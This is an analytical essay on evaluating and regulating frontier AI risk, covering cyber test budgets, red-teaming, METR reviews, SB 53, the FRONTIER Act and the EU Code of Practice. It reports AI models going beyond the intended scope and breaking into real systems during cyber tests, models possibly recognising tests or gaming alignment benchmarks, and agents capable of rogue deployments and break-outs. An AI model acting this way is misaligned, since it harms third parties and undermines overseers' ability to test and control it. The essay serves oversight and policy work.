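In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, testers hide a protected piece of data on a simulated network and tell the model to retrieve it. They give the model tools and a limit on the tokens it can read and write, and usually switch off its cyber safeguards. A *cyber range* is a larger simulated network where the model must link many such steps. Success in either test is stronger evidence than a good score on a question set, because the model has carried out the attack and not just described it. Success does not prove that the model could break into a bank, since a simulated network may have no staff who notice an intruder and respond.

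Failure is harder to interpret, because a model that fails a test may pass it when allowed to use more tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, reports an example in *More compute, more capability*. AISI estimates that one of its ranges, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens.

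An agent uses tokens at every step as it reads the output of its last command, reasons about what to try next, and writes another command. Long tasks take more steps, and the agent also needs tokens to correct its mistakes. AISI compared the most token-efficient successful runs on 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, and found that the tokens required rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. When the token budget runs out, the run stops and the testers record a failure, as they would if the model were incapable of the task. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these include the attacks that would worry a regulator most.

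When AISI raised its token cap for runs on narrower cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about two hours to about 14. The higher cap also made the past year's progress look about 60% steeper. Assuming a price of $5 per million tokens, 30 million tokens would cost $150. A tester who stopped after spending $15 would have told the regulator that the model could not complete the range, when anyone with the same access and $150 could have seen it do so.

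This is one form of *under-elicitation*, which means failing to get a model to show its full ability. Bad instructions or missing tools can have the same result. AISI's remedy is to test at several budgets and report the scores as a curve. A score that is still rising at the largest budget is only a lower bound. AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which more computing no longer lets a model solve harder tasks, and to predict results at large budgets from smaller runs. Larger budgets don't always help, and on a healthcare benchmark every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, as it can in coding and hacking.

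A regulator could reasonably reject any report that a model "cannot" do something unless the report states the testing budget and shows that the model's performance leveled off as that budget increased.

### Red-teaming, and safeguards that fail later

In *red-teaming*, skilled people attack a system as an enemy would. They may try to talk a model out of its refusals, get harmful answers past its filters, or get a misbehaving agent past the company's monitoring. The developer provides access and perhaps inside knowledge, and the red team reports which attacks worked and how much effort each took.

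A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but a failed one shows only that a few people did not find one in the time they had. A released model may have millions of users, and some of them will keep trying for months. A failed attack is more reassuring when the testers had more time and more inside knowledge. METR's study of the four companies, for example, drew on an exercise in which red-teamers worked from within Anthropic. A report should therefore state how many hours the team had and what it knew.

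Red-teaming measures how well safeguards work at the time of the test, but safeguards can stop working later. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that month, draws attention to a gap in one of Anthropic's filters for dangerous material that went unnoticed for eleven months. After discovering the gap, the company revised part of its rating of chemical and biological risk for the worse. If a red team had tested the filter before the gap appeared, its findings would have been correct at the time but would have become wrong without anyone knowing.

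Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors state the conditions each finding depends on, and that the finding lapse when any of them no longer holds. Automated checks would run between full audits, and a new release or a serious incident would prompt a fresh review. To check filters, a developer could simply send test requests through the live system every day and raise an alarm when one that should be blocked gets through.

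### Tests of the model's own conduct

A model may also do harm that no user asked for. Researchers call a model *misaligned* when it does not behave as its developer intended. To test for this, they put the model in situations where it could deceive its user, sabotage its work or exceed its permissions. They run each situation many times, read the transcripts and count how often the model misbehaves.

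Cyber exercises have produced some of this evidence by accident. When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 on a capture-the-flag task with internet access, the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was then its normal practice but no longer is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. An evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had misconfigured the simulation.

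If a model in these four incidents believed that everything around it was simulated, its attack on a real company does not show that it would knowingly harm one. But a model that fails to notice that its target is real, or does not check, can still do a great deal of damage. Anthropic itself has wavered on how to explain the incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that it wrote to Congress blaming the misconfiguration instead of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled this better.

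Rare harmful behavior is easy to miss. If a model does something harmful in one run out of a thousand, a tester who runs it 43 times will see nothing wrong about 96% of the time. If all of *n* runs go well, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with that confidence would take about three million clean runs under conditions that resemble real use.

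Tests may not show how dangerous a model is, because a model that recognises a test can behave better than it otherwise would. In its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with the company mainly over this possibility. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is also hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to game the alignment benchmarks.

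In its August report, Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked strong abilities to do harm covertly, that the misalignment it knew about would do little damage, and that severe misalignment it did not know about was very unlikely to be present throughout a model. It rated the risk as low. In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence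 suggested.

If a model is safe because it cannot yet do serious harm, the next model needs a new assessment. In June, METR's software tasks could already not measure the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities. METR's study of the four companies concluded that internal agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made these deployments hard to shut down, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

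The doubt about detection is more serious, because a test that finds no problem is little comfort if nobody has checked that it can find one. One way to check is to deliberately train a model with a hidden fault and see whether testers who do not know about the fault can find it. Testers can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and compare its behavior in tests with records of its ordinary work. None of this guarantees that testers would catch a model capable of hiding its intentions, and Cotra thinks researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

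### Records of real use

Records from a model in use avoid the problem of artificial tests. They include conversations, logs of what agents did, accident reports and attempts at misuse that the developer blocked. A developer can use them to count how often certain events happen. Amodei cites blocked attempts that may have been aimed at biological weapons as a reason for Anthropic's strict biological filters. But developers get this evidence only after people have had access to the model, and it covers only what somebody recorded and then looked for.

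Anthropic's search for break-ins shows that a review of test records can miss incidents. The company first used AI agents to scan about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents and announced them on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it came across another set with internet access that the scan had missed, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and agents' logs. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

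The wider search is much better evidence than the original one, although it depends on a Claude model correctly judging the conduct of other Claude models. Anthropic found the fourth incident only because it had to prepare its records for somebody else, which suggests that letting an outsider choose what to search would be a practical remedy.

### Dependence on the developer

An outside tester can see only what the developer provides. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR ten working days of access, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR (2026) drafted its summary without pay, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved the final version. The October review of the misalignment section relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing.

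METR's study of the four companies had better terms. The companies shared their most capable internal models and could not block the report, but any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the study's design.

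Access has since improved at Anthropic. On 15 October the company announced that it was giving six METR staff almost the same use of its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and that it would have no veto over METR's published risk analysis, according to a Japanese news site (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). But Anthropic gives this access voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits, and place the best practice of January 2026 at the lowest. The next level requires more private information and less reliance on the company's word. Only at the highest level, which they consider not yet feasible, could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

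More access can change the findings. After an assessment that included extensive private data, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

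That is a fair reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but a weaker reason to keep it from a regulator. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Officials with the full report could judge for themselves whether the evidence supports a rating of "low".

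## From test results to a finding that a model is a threat

A rating such as "low" is a judgement, and no test produces it directly. Suppose a model completes a difficult simulated cyberattack in three runs out of ten. Before officials can call it a threat, they have to decide which harm worries them, how large and how likely it must be, and what to compare the model with. They also need to know how strong the proof must be, and whether the developer or the government must supply it. Two officials with the same results can disagree about the model because they answered one of these questions differently.

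### The harm, its size and its likelihood

American texts specify the size of the harm in figures, unlike the EU's AI Act. The figures below for the FRONTIER Act come from its July version (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised. New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's definition. In these texts, a "foundation model" is a general-purpose model trained on broad data.

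| | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk |
| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same | "Significant impact" on the EU market, with no figure |
| Must one incident cause it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Likelihood | "Foreseeable and material" | Same | Actual or reasonably foreseeable effects |
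| Help with weapons | "Expert-level" help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Help "not publicly available" with those or with cyber weapons | No list in the definition |
| Excluded | Information available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model | Same | Risks not specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models |

SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic only if it meets two conditions, one on the size of the harm and one on the kind of incident. A model that escapes its developer's control but could do at most $10 million of damage poses no catastrophic risk under the statute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a think tank's summary of the law, lists the two conditions as if either were enough, which would make the law far broader than it is. California's wording also appears to leave out cyberattacks that a criminal closely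 supervises. The FRONTIER Act covers these by adding cyber weapons.

None of these texts gives likelihood as a number, so a court would have to decide whether a "material" risk means one in ten or one in ten thousand. But the wording still matters. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act about "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that this version required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. If a model has a 5% chance of helping someone release a deadly virus, that is arguably a foreseeable and material risk, but few people would call the deaths a probable consequence. California's wording is therefore better for a regulator who wants to act early.

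The EU's definition covers harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm can spread at scale through products built on a model. A model that manipulated voters in several countries could qualify. It would not qualify in California unless people were also hurt or property damaged. The drawback of the EU's definition is that providers cannot tell from it how much harm is too much.

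### Harm that adds up, and incidents without harm

The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up gradually. If an agent broke into company accounts without supervision and stole $600,000 each time, 2,000 times in a year, the thefts would total $1.2 billion. Under SB 53, each would be a separate incident far below the threshold, unless a court treated the series as one. In June 2026 Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Its definition of catastrophic risk left out "single incident", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so the same thefts together would exceed the threshold. The words returned in the FRONTIER Act the following month.

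A reason to keep these words is that, without them, only the list of conduct in the definition would stop it from eventually covering every popular model. If a model has a billion users and plays a part in serious injury to one in ten million of them, 100 people are injured. A compromise would be to add up the harm over a fixed period, such as a year, when it comes from the same fault in the same model.

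Some definitions also apply before anyone has been hurt. American laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents", and in California a loss of control counts as one only if it causes harm. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about the FRONTIER Act, points out that three of that bill's four triggers for a report require no harm: unauthorised access to the weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The post, which was not written by a lawyer, reads loss of control as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment. On that reading, a developer would have to report a break-out like the one that reached Hugging Face in July even if it did no damage.

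The same post objects that the government could see a lot but act only on large events, because an emergency order requires an "imminent catastrophic risk". That bar may be lower than it looks, because the bill defines the term as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a chance of harm. Under a literal reading, a model that today has a small but material chance of causing a disaster in three years already poses a "present" risk, so the word "imminent" adds almost nothing. A court might well read the definition more narrowly. Under either reading, officials could use a harmless break-out as evidence without waiting for casualties.

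### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A model crosses a *capability threshold* when it can do a particular thing, such as guide a novice through making a known virus. It crosses a *risk threshold* when the chance of a particular harm exceeds a limit, for example a one in 100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills more than 50 people.

Companies mostly use capability thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues quote several from early 2025. Anthropic required stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Google set its cyberattack threshold at help that cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. That number describes how much help an attacker gets, without estimating how many attacks to expect.

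Legislators have mostly done the same. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish "risk thresholds", but these are in effect capability thresholds, because developers would use them to assess whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk". Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems based on what they are deemed capable of.

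Test results alone cannot establish how great a threat a model poses, mainly because a developer can test what the model does but not how many people will try to misuse it. In an invented example, 20 people a year seriously try to make a biological weapon, and safeguards stop nine in ten of them from getting the model's help. For each of the others, the model raises the chance of success by 0.4 percentage points. The model therefore adds 20 × 0.1 × 0.004 = 0.008, or about 0.8 percentage points, to the yearly chance of an attack. With 200 would-be attackers, it adds nearly 8 points, although the test results are the same. Trials with and without the model can estimate the 0.4 points, and red-teaming gives some idea of how many people the safeguards stop, but nobody has a good count of would-be attackers. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, can set limits on the probability of an accident because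 they have decades of operating records for similar reactors.

Capability thresholds don't account for the circumstances in which a model is used. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the problem by contrasting the safety of a knife with the safety of a knife on a playground. A capable model behind strong filters and identity checks may be less dangerous than a weaker one whose weights anyone can download. Crossing a threshold is therefore a good reason to require safeguards, but a decision to withhold a model also needs a rough estimate of the risk that remains with safeguards in place. That estimate should give wide ranges for the figures nobody can measure.

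A blueprint for federal law that OpenAI published in June goes some way towards this. Companies would fit their risk assessments to how they release a model and explain why the remaining risks are under control. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that OpenAI never defined "severe risk", although the provisions on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. She adds that there is no accepted way to measure two of the dangers OpenAI wants to evaluate: loss of control and AI systems that speed up their own development.

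The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a risk threshold in its rules for independent verification organisations, private auditors that the government would license. They would judge whether a developer has reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough that the expected benefits outweigh it, considering the probability and size of both. An auditor who simply compared expected values could accept a 10% yearly chance of a $20 billion disaster, an expected loss of $2 billion a year, if the model brought $5 billion a year in benefits. Much of that benefit would go to the developer and its customers, while the disaster could harm anyone. An upper limit on the risk, regardless of the benefits, would prevent this result.

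### Marginal risk, and the choice of comparison

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers focus on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of older technologies such as search engines. The argument is strong because withholding a model that only repeats what a library book contains barely slows down a determined attacker. Judging models by total risk would also attribute to them attacks that would have happened anyway.

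Comparing a new model with other available models can hide a growing risk. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of making a particular weapon with the internet alone, and each new model raises that chance by a fifth relative to the best model already available. Every developer can truthfully tell the regulator that its release adds little. After ten releases the chance is about 6%, yet no single release looks responsible. Two developers with equally dangerous models can likewise each argue that their model adds no risk because the other is available, though restricting both would remove the danger.

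The exclusion in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act largely prevents a developer from escaping the definition by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions, because it applies only to information from a source other than a foundation model. The Boston virus trial used a similar baseline, since its control group had only the internet. However, the FRONTIER Act's drafters may have accidentally reopened the gap. The bill covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", with no exception for help from other models, so a developer could argue that anything a rival's public model provides is publicly available. Adding "from a source other than a foundation model" to that provision would close the gap.

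A fixed baseline is not enough to determine whether restricting a model would help. Once a model with the same ability is free to download, withholding another may achieve very little, however dangerous both are by the fixed standard. It makes sense to use the baseline without AI models when deciding whether a model is dangerous, and the current market when deciding whether a restriction would help. A regulator that uses only the current market for both decisions will miss a gradual rise in danger.

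### How much a warning from a test is worth

Even a good test makes mistakes, and the share of dangerous models among those tested affects what a result means. In an invented example, 10% of covered models are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 15% of the rest. Far fewer than 1,000 covered models exist, but that number makes the arithmetic easy:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
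|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not dangerous | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 215 | 785 | 1,000 |

Of the 215 flagged models, 80 are dangerous, so a flagged model has about a 37% chance of being dangerous. Of the 785 cleared models, 20 are dangerous, or about 2.5%. A regulator that banned every flagged model would ban 135 harmless models along with the 80 dangerous ones.

A delay for a second test is less burdensome than a ban and greatly improves the evidence. If the second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it flags 64 of the 80 dangerous models again, but only about 20 of the 135 harmless ones. A model flagged twice has about a 76% chance of being dangerous, which is a much stronger basis for a ban. A model flagged once and then cleared has about a 12% chance, slightly higher than before any testing. A developer should therefore not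 be able to cancel a bad result with one good one, or keep testing until the model passes.

Errors in real tests are rarely independent. If two tests both allow the model too few tokens, or the model recognises both as tests, the second result adds little evidence. The second round should use a different method and preferably different testers.

The share of dangerous models also depends on which models the law covers. If a lower computing threshold brings in many harmless models and the share falls to 1%, a flagged model has only about a 5% chance of being dangerous. A flag in a wide first screen should therefore lead to further tests and very little else, but this is not a reason to keep the threshold high.

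The probability needed to justify restricting a model depends on how severe the harm would be. A 37% chance that a model could help kill thousands of people would justify a long delay, and perhaps a ban if release could not be undone. The 2.5% chance for cleared models is also not negligible, so developers still need to monitor them after release.

### Who has to prove it

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

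| | Developer must show safety | Government must show danger |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive evidence | The model stays unreleased | The model stays available |
| More common mistake | Withholding a harmless model | Allowing a dangerous one |
| Example | MONITOR Act: no release without approval | FRONTIER Act, July text: the Commerce Secretary must justify an emergency order |

The outcome can depend on whether the developer must prove safety or the government must prove danger. METR's October verdict on Anthropic was that the risk was probably low but the evidence was inadequate. On that evidence, Anthropic would probably fail to prove safety to a high standard, and the government would fail to prove danger.

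One argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they have the models, staff and test records, so they can produce evidence more cheaply than anyone else. Another is that if a company may release any model that nobody has proved dangerous, even an honest company has little reason to look for evidence of danger. Bommasani and colleagues recall that tobacco companies suppressed independent research, though they do not accuse AI companies of the same motives. Finally, a mass-casualty attack is irreversible, whereas a company that has to hold back a harmless model can still release it a few months later.

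The best argument against requiring developers to prove that a general-purpose model is safe is that nobody can. Such a model has too many possible uses to test, and ruling out even a rare fault takes millions of runs. A strict rule could therefore let officials refuse any model, including one they disliked for political reasons. It would also favour large companies. Khan likens audits and evaluations before release to a tollbooth for startups on their way into the top tier, and whether startups can afford them depends on who pays. If the government instead has to state its evidence that a model is a threat, the developer can answer it and a court can check it.

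Under either rule, regulators may have to act before good evidence exists. Bommasani and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", a term from an earlier international report on AI safety. Early measures may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting may leave a society unprepared. They argue that policy can rest on prediction as well as observed harm, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. But physicists can predict the damage from an explosion far better than anyone can predict what people will do with a language model. In the Boston trial, for example, forecasts of the success rate for participants with models were about five times too high. Prediction is a good enough reason to require more testing, but a weaker reason to impose a permanent ban.

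Deadlines can shift the burden without changing anyone's formal duties. OpenAI's blueprint would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, to evaluate a model before release. CAISI could not block the model, however, and Khan notes that the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to finish on time, the developer could therefore proceed as if the evaluation had been favourable. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail.

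The most workable approach is probably to shift the burden of proof from the developer to the government as restrictions get heavier. Before release, developers would have to provide test results and access to the model, and refusing would be enough to justify a delay. If the model was flagged, the developer would have to explain the result or fix the problem. To impose a long ban, the government would have to prove its case, and by then it should have the evidence.

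The FRONTIER Act follows part of this pattern. A provisional order would need only a "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk, while a final order would need a written finding that states its factual basis. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* confirms that the Secretary would bear the burden of proof at a hearing. The standard there is "adequate evidence", which is not in the bill's list of definitions. One flag with a 37% chance of being right would be inadequate if the Secretary had to show that the model was more likely than not to be dangerous. But the Secretary has to show only a material risk, and a 37% chance is surely that.

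The bill's rules on technical proof also have a loophole. Before making a finding, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the Secretary has published. A Secretary who had published no methods would not have to prepare an assessment, so Congress should require the Secretary both to publish methods and to prepare the assessment.

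## Disclosure, incident reports and outside audits

Because developers hold most of the evidence about their own models, most laws and bills on frontier models begin with duties that apply to every covered model, dangerous or not. Developers must report serious incidents and publish how they manage risk, and some bills would also require outside audits. Many of these duties follow California's SB 53.

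### How SB 53 grew out of a veto

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the law that Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the earlier bill. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to have an outside audit every year and be able to shut a model down. The penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat offence. At the rough prices used earlier, the penalty for a first offence involving a training run of 10^26 operations would have been at most $14 million.

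The expert report that Newsom commissioned emphasised transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that this encouraged Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, to build the report's findings into SB 53 in the summer of 2025. SB 53 kept SB 1047's provisions on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the mandatory audits and the shutdown duty.

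### What SB 53 requires

Large frontier developers have the heaviest duties. Each must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*. According to the signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces, the framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the risks from internal use.

The law lets each company decide what its framework says. A developer could set a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years and still comply by publishing it. But breaking a promise in the framework now violates state law, which it did not when companies published these documents voluntarily.

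A company can also change its promises, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore relax a threshold on 1 March, release a model the next day and explain the change on 31 March.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report on a model by the day of its release, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Since the report can appear on the day of release, outsiders may have no time to object before customers get the model.

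A large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. It does so every three months unless it notifies the office in writing of another "reasonable schedule." The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, has almost the same rule, but the regulator would have to agree to the schedule.

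SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full version for five years but don't have to send it to the state. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would receive an unredacted copy. This rule is better, given that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in its October assessment.

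### Incidents and penalties

A frontier developer must report a *critical safety incident* to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than these deadlines, because it leaves out most near misses. A developer has to report the theft of all a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, only if it leads to a death or injury. Short of a catastrophe, a break-out like the one that reached Hugging Face in July would therefore be reportable only if it hurt someone, or if the agents had deceived the developer to get past its controls and so materially increased catastrophic risk. Officials need reports of harmless escapes too if they want to know how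 often agents escape. Singer and colleagues, who broadly support SB 53, write that California must still ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic spent about $1 million on computing and infrastructure every 15 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Smaller ones must also publish release reports and report incidents, but the clause sets no fine if they don't.

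### Employees who talk to outsiders

Staff are often the first to know when a company breaks its own framework. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that protected reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

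The protection applies only if the employee tells the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not mention outside evaluators.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why that omission could matter. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI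 says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public accounts don't show who is right. A company has a legitimate interest in controlling what information it releases, since an outside evaluator may see trade secrets or details of security weaknesses. But if staff fear losing their jobs for answering an evaluator's questions, the evaluator will learn less and may not know it. Even if Korbak's account is accurate, SB 53's new whistleblower section might not protect statements made to METR, though it could cover the same concerns raised with a manager or the attorney general.

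A law giving auditors the right to question staff would help, because employees who answered would be helping their company meet a legal duty. The July FRONTIER Act includes this right. Protecting those employees from retaliation would strengthen the bill, but the sponsors' summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no whistleblower protection.

### SB 53's first year

Little is publicly known about SB 53's first year, partly because the statute keeps much of the reporting confidential. Incident reports, summaries on internal use and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals for the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Until those figures appear, outsiders have no official way of knowing how many incident reports, if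 any, the state has received.

Developers disclose more in their own publications. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* was detailed enough for critics to find the eleven-month gap in the company's filter and question its reasoning. But the METR reviewers who read the internal version thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The actual situation is probably somewhat worse than published documents indicate.

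In February 2026, *Fortune* reported an early allegation of a breach. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capability as high, and the Midas Project read the framework as requiring protection against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It said the wording was ambiguous and the extra safeguards were meant for models that could also work on their own over long periods.

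The argument was about a passage that OpenAI itself had written. Under SB 53, a precise promise is riskier for a company than a vague one, because a watchdog or a court can more easily tell when the company has broken it. Over time, this could push companies towards frameworks that commit them to very little, unless someone else sets minimum requirements.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

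SB 53 inspired the laws in New York and Illinois, as Singer and colleagues note. New York's amended RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois adds rules for outside evaluators. Neither law applies until 1 January 2027.

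The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents, but it states these duties in general terms. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. Its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

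A company that follows the chapter first writes a framework, as in California, and gives the full version to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For each model, it must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model and compares the results with criteria for acceptable risk it set beforehand. It may release the model only if the risk is acceptable, and it sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release.

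The company must also use independent outside evaluators unless the model is demonstrably similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company searched early and could not find anyone qualified.

Companies must meet the Act's duties whether or not they sign the code. Those that sign can show that they meet these duties by following the code, and the Commission has said it will focus on checking that they follow it. Other companies have to show compliance by other means and can expect more questions. Meta declined to sign in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

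The code therefore prohibits releasing a model whose risk is unacceptable, which SB 53 does not. This rule is limited because the company sets the criteria and judges its own results. But the AI Office receives the full reasoning and can challenge it, whereas California receives mostly summaries. The public may see less in Europe, since the code requires companies to publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

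| | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety framework | The developer | The developer, following the code's method | The developer, subject to federal minimum requirements |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
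| Outside check | Not required | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Yearly audit for large developers; a licensed verifier as well for the largest |
| Maximum fine for breaking these duties | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day |

### How audits would work under the FRONTIER Act

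The July version of the FRONTIER Act had three sponsors from each party and went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would create two kinds of outside check with different purposes.

A large developer would hire an auditor every year for a *compliance audit*, which would determine whether the developer had followed its own framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the findings. Passing the audit would not show that the framework was good enough.

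An *independent verification organisation* would assess whether the company's safety measures were adequate. This would apply only to "very large" developers, which the bill defines by revenue and AI spending. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers after examining their methods, staff qualifications and independence from the industry. A verifier would review the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including safeguards for internal use. The company would have to provide unredacted records and access to systems and staff, and the verifier would have to disclose any limits on what it could examine.

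The bill sets out a timetable for each assessment:

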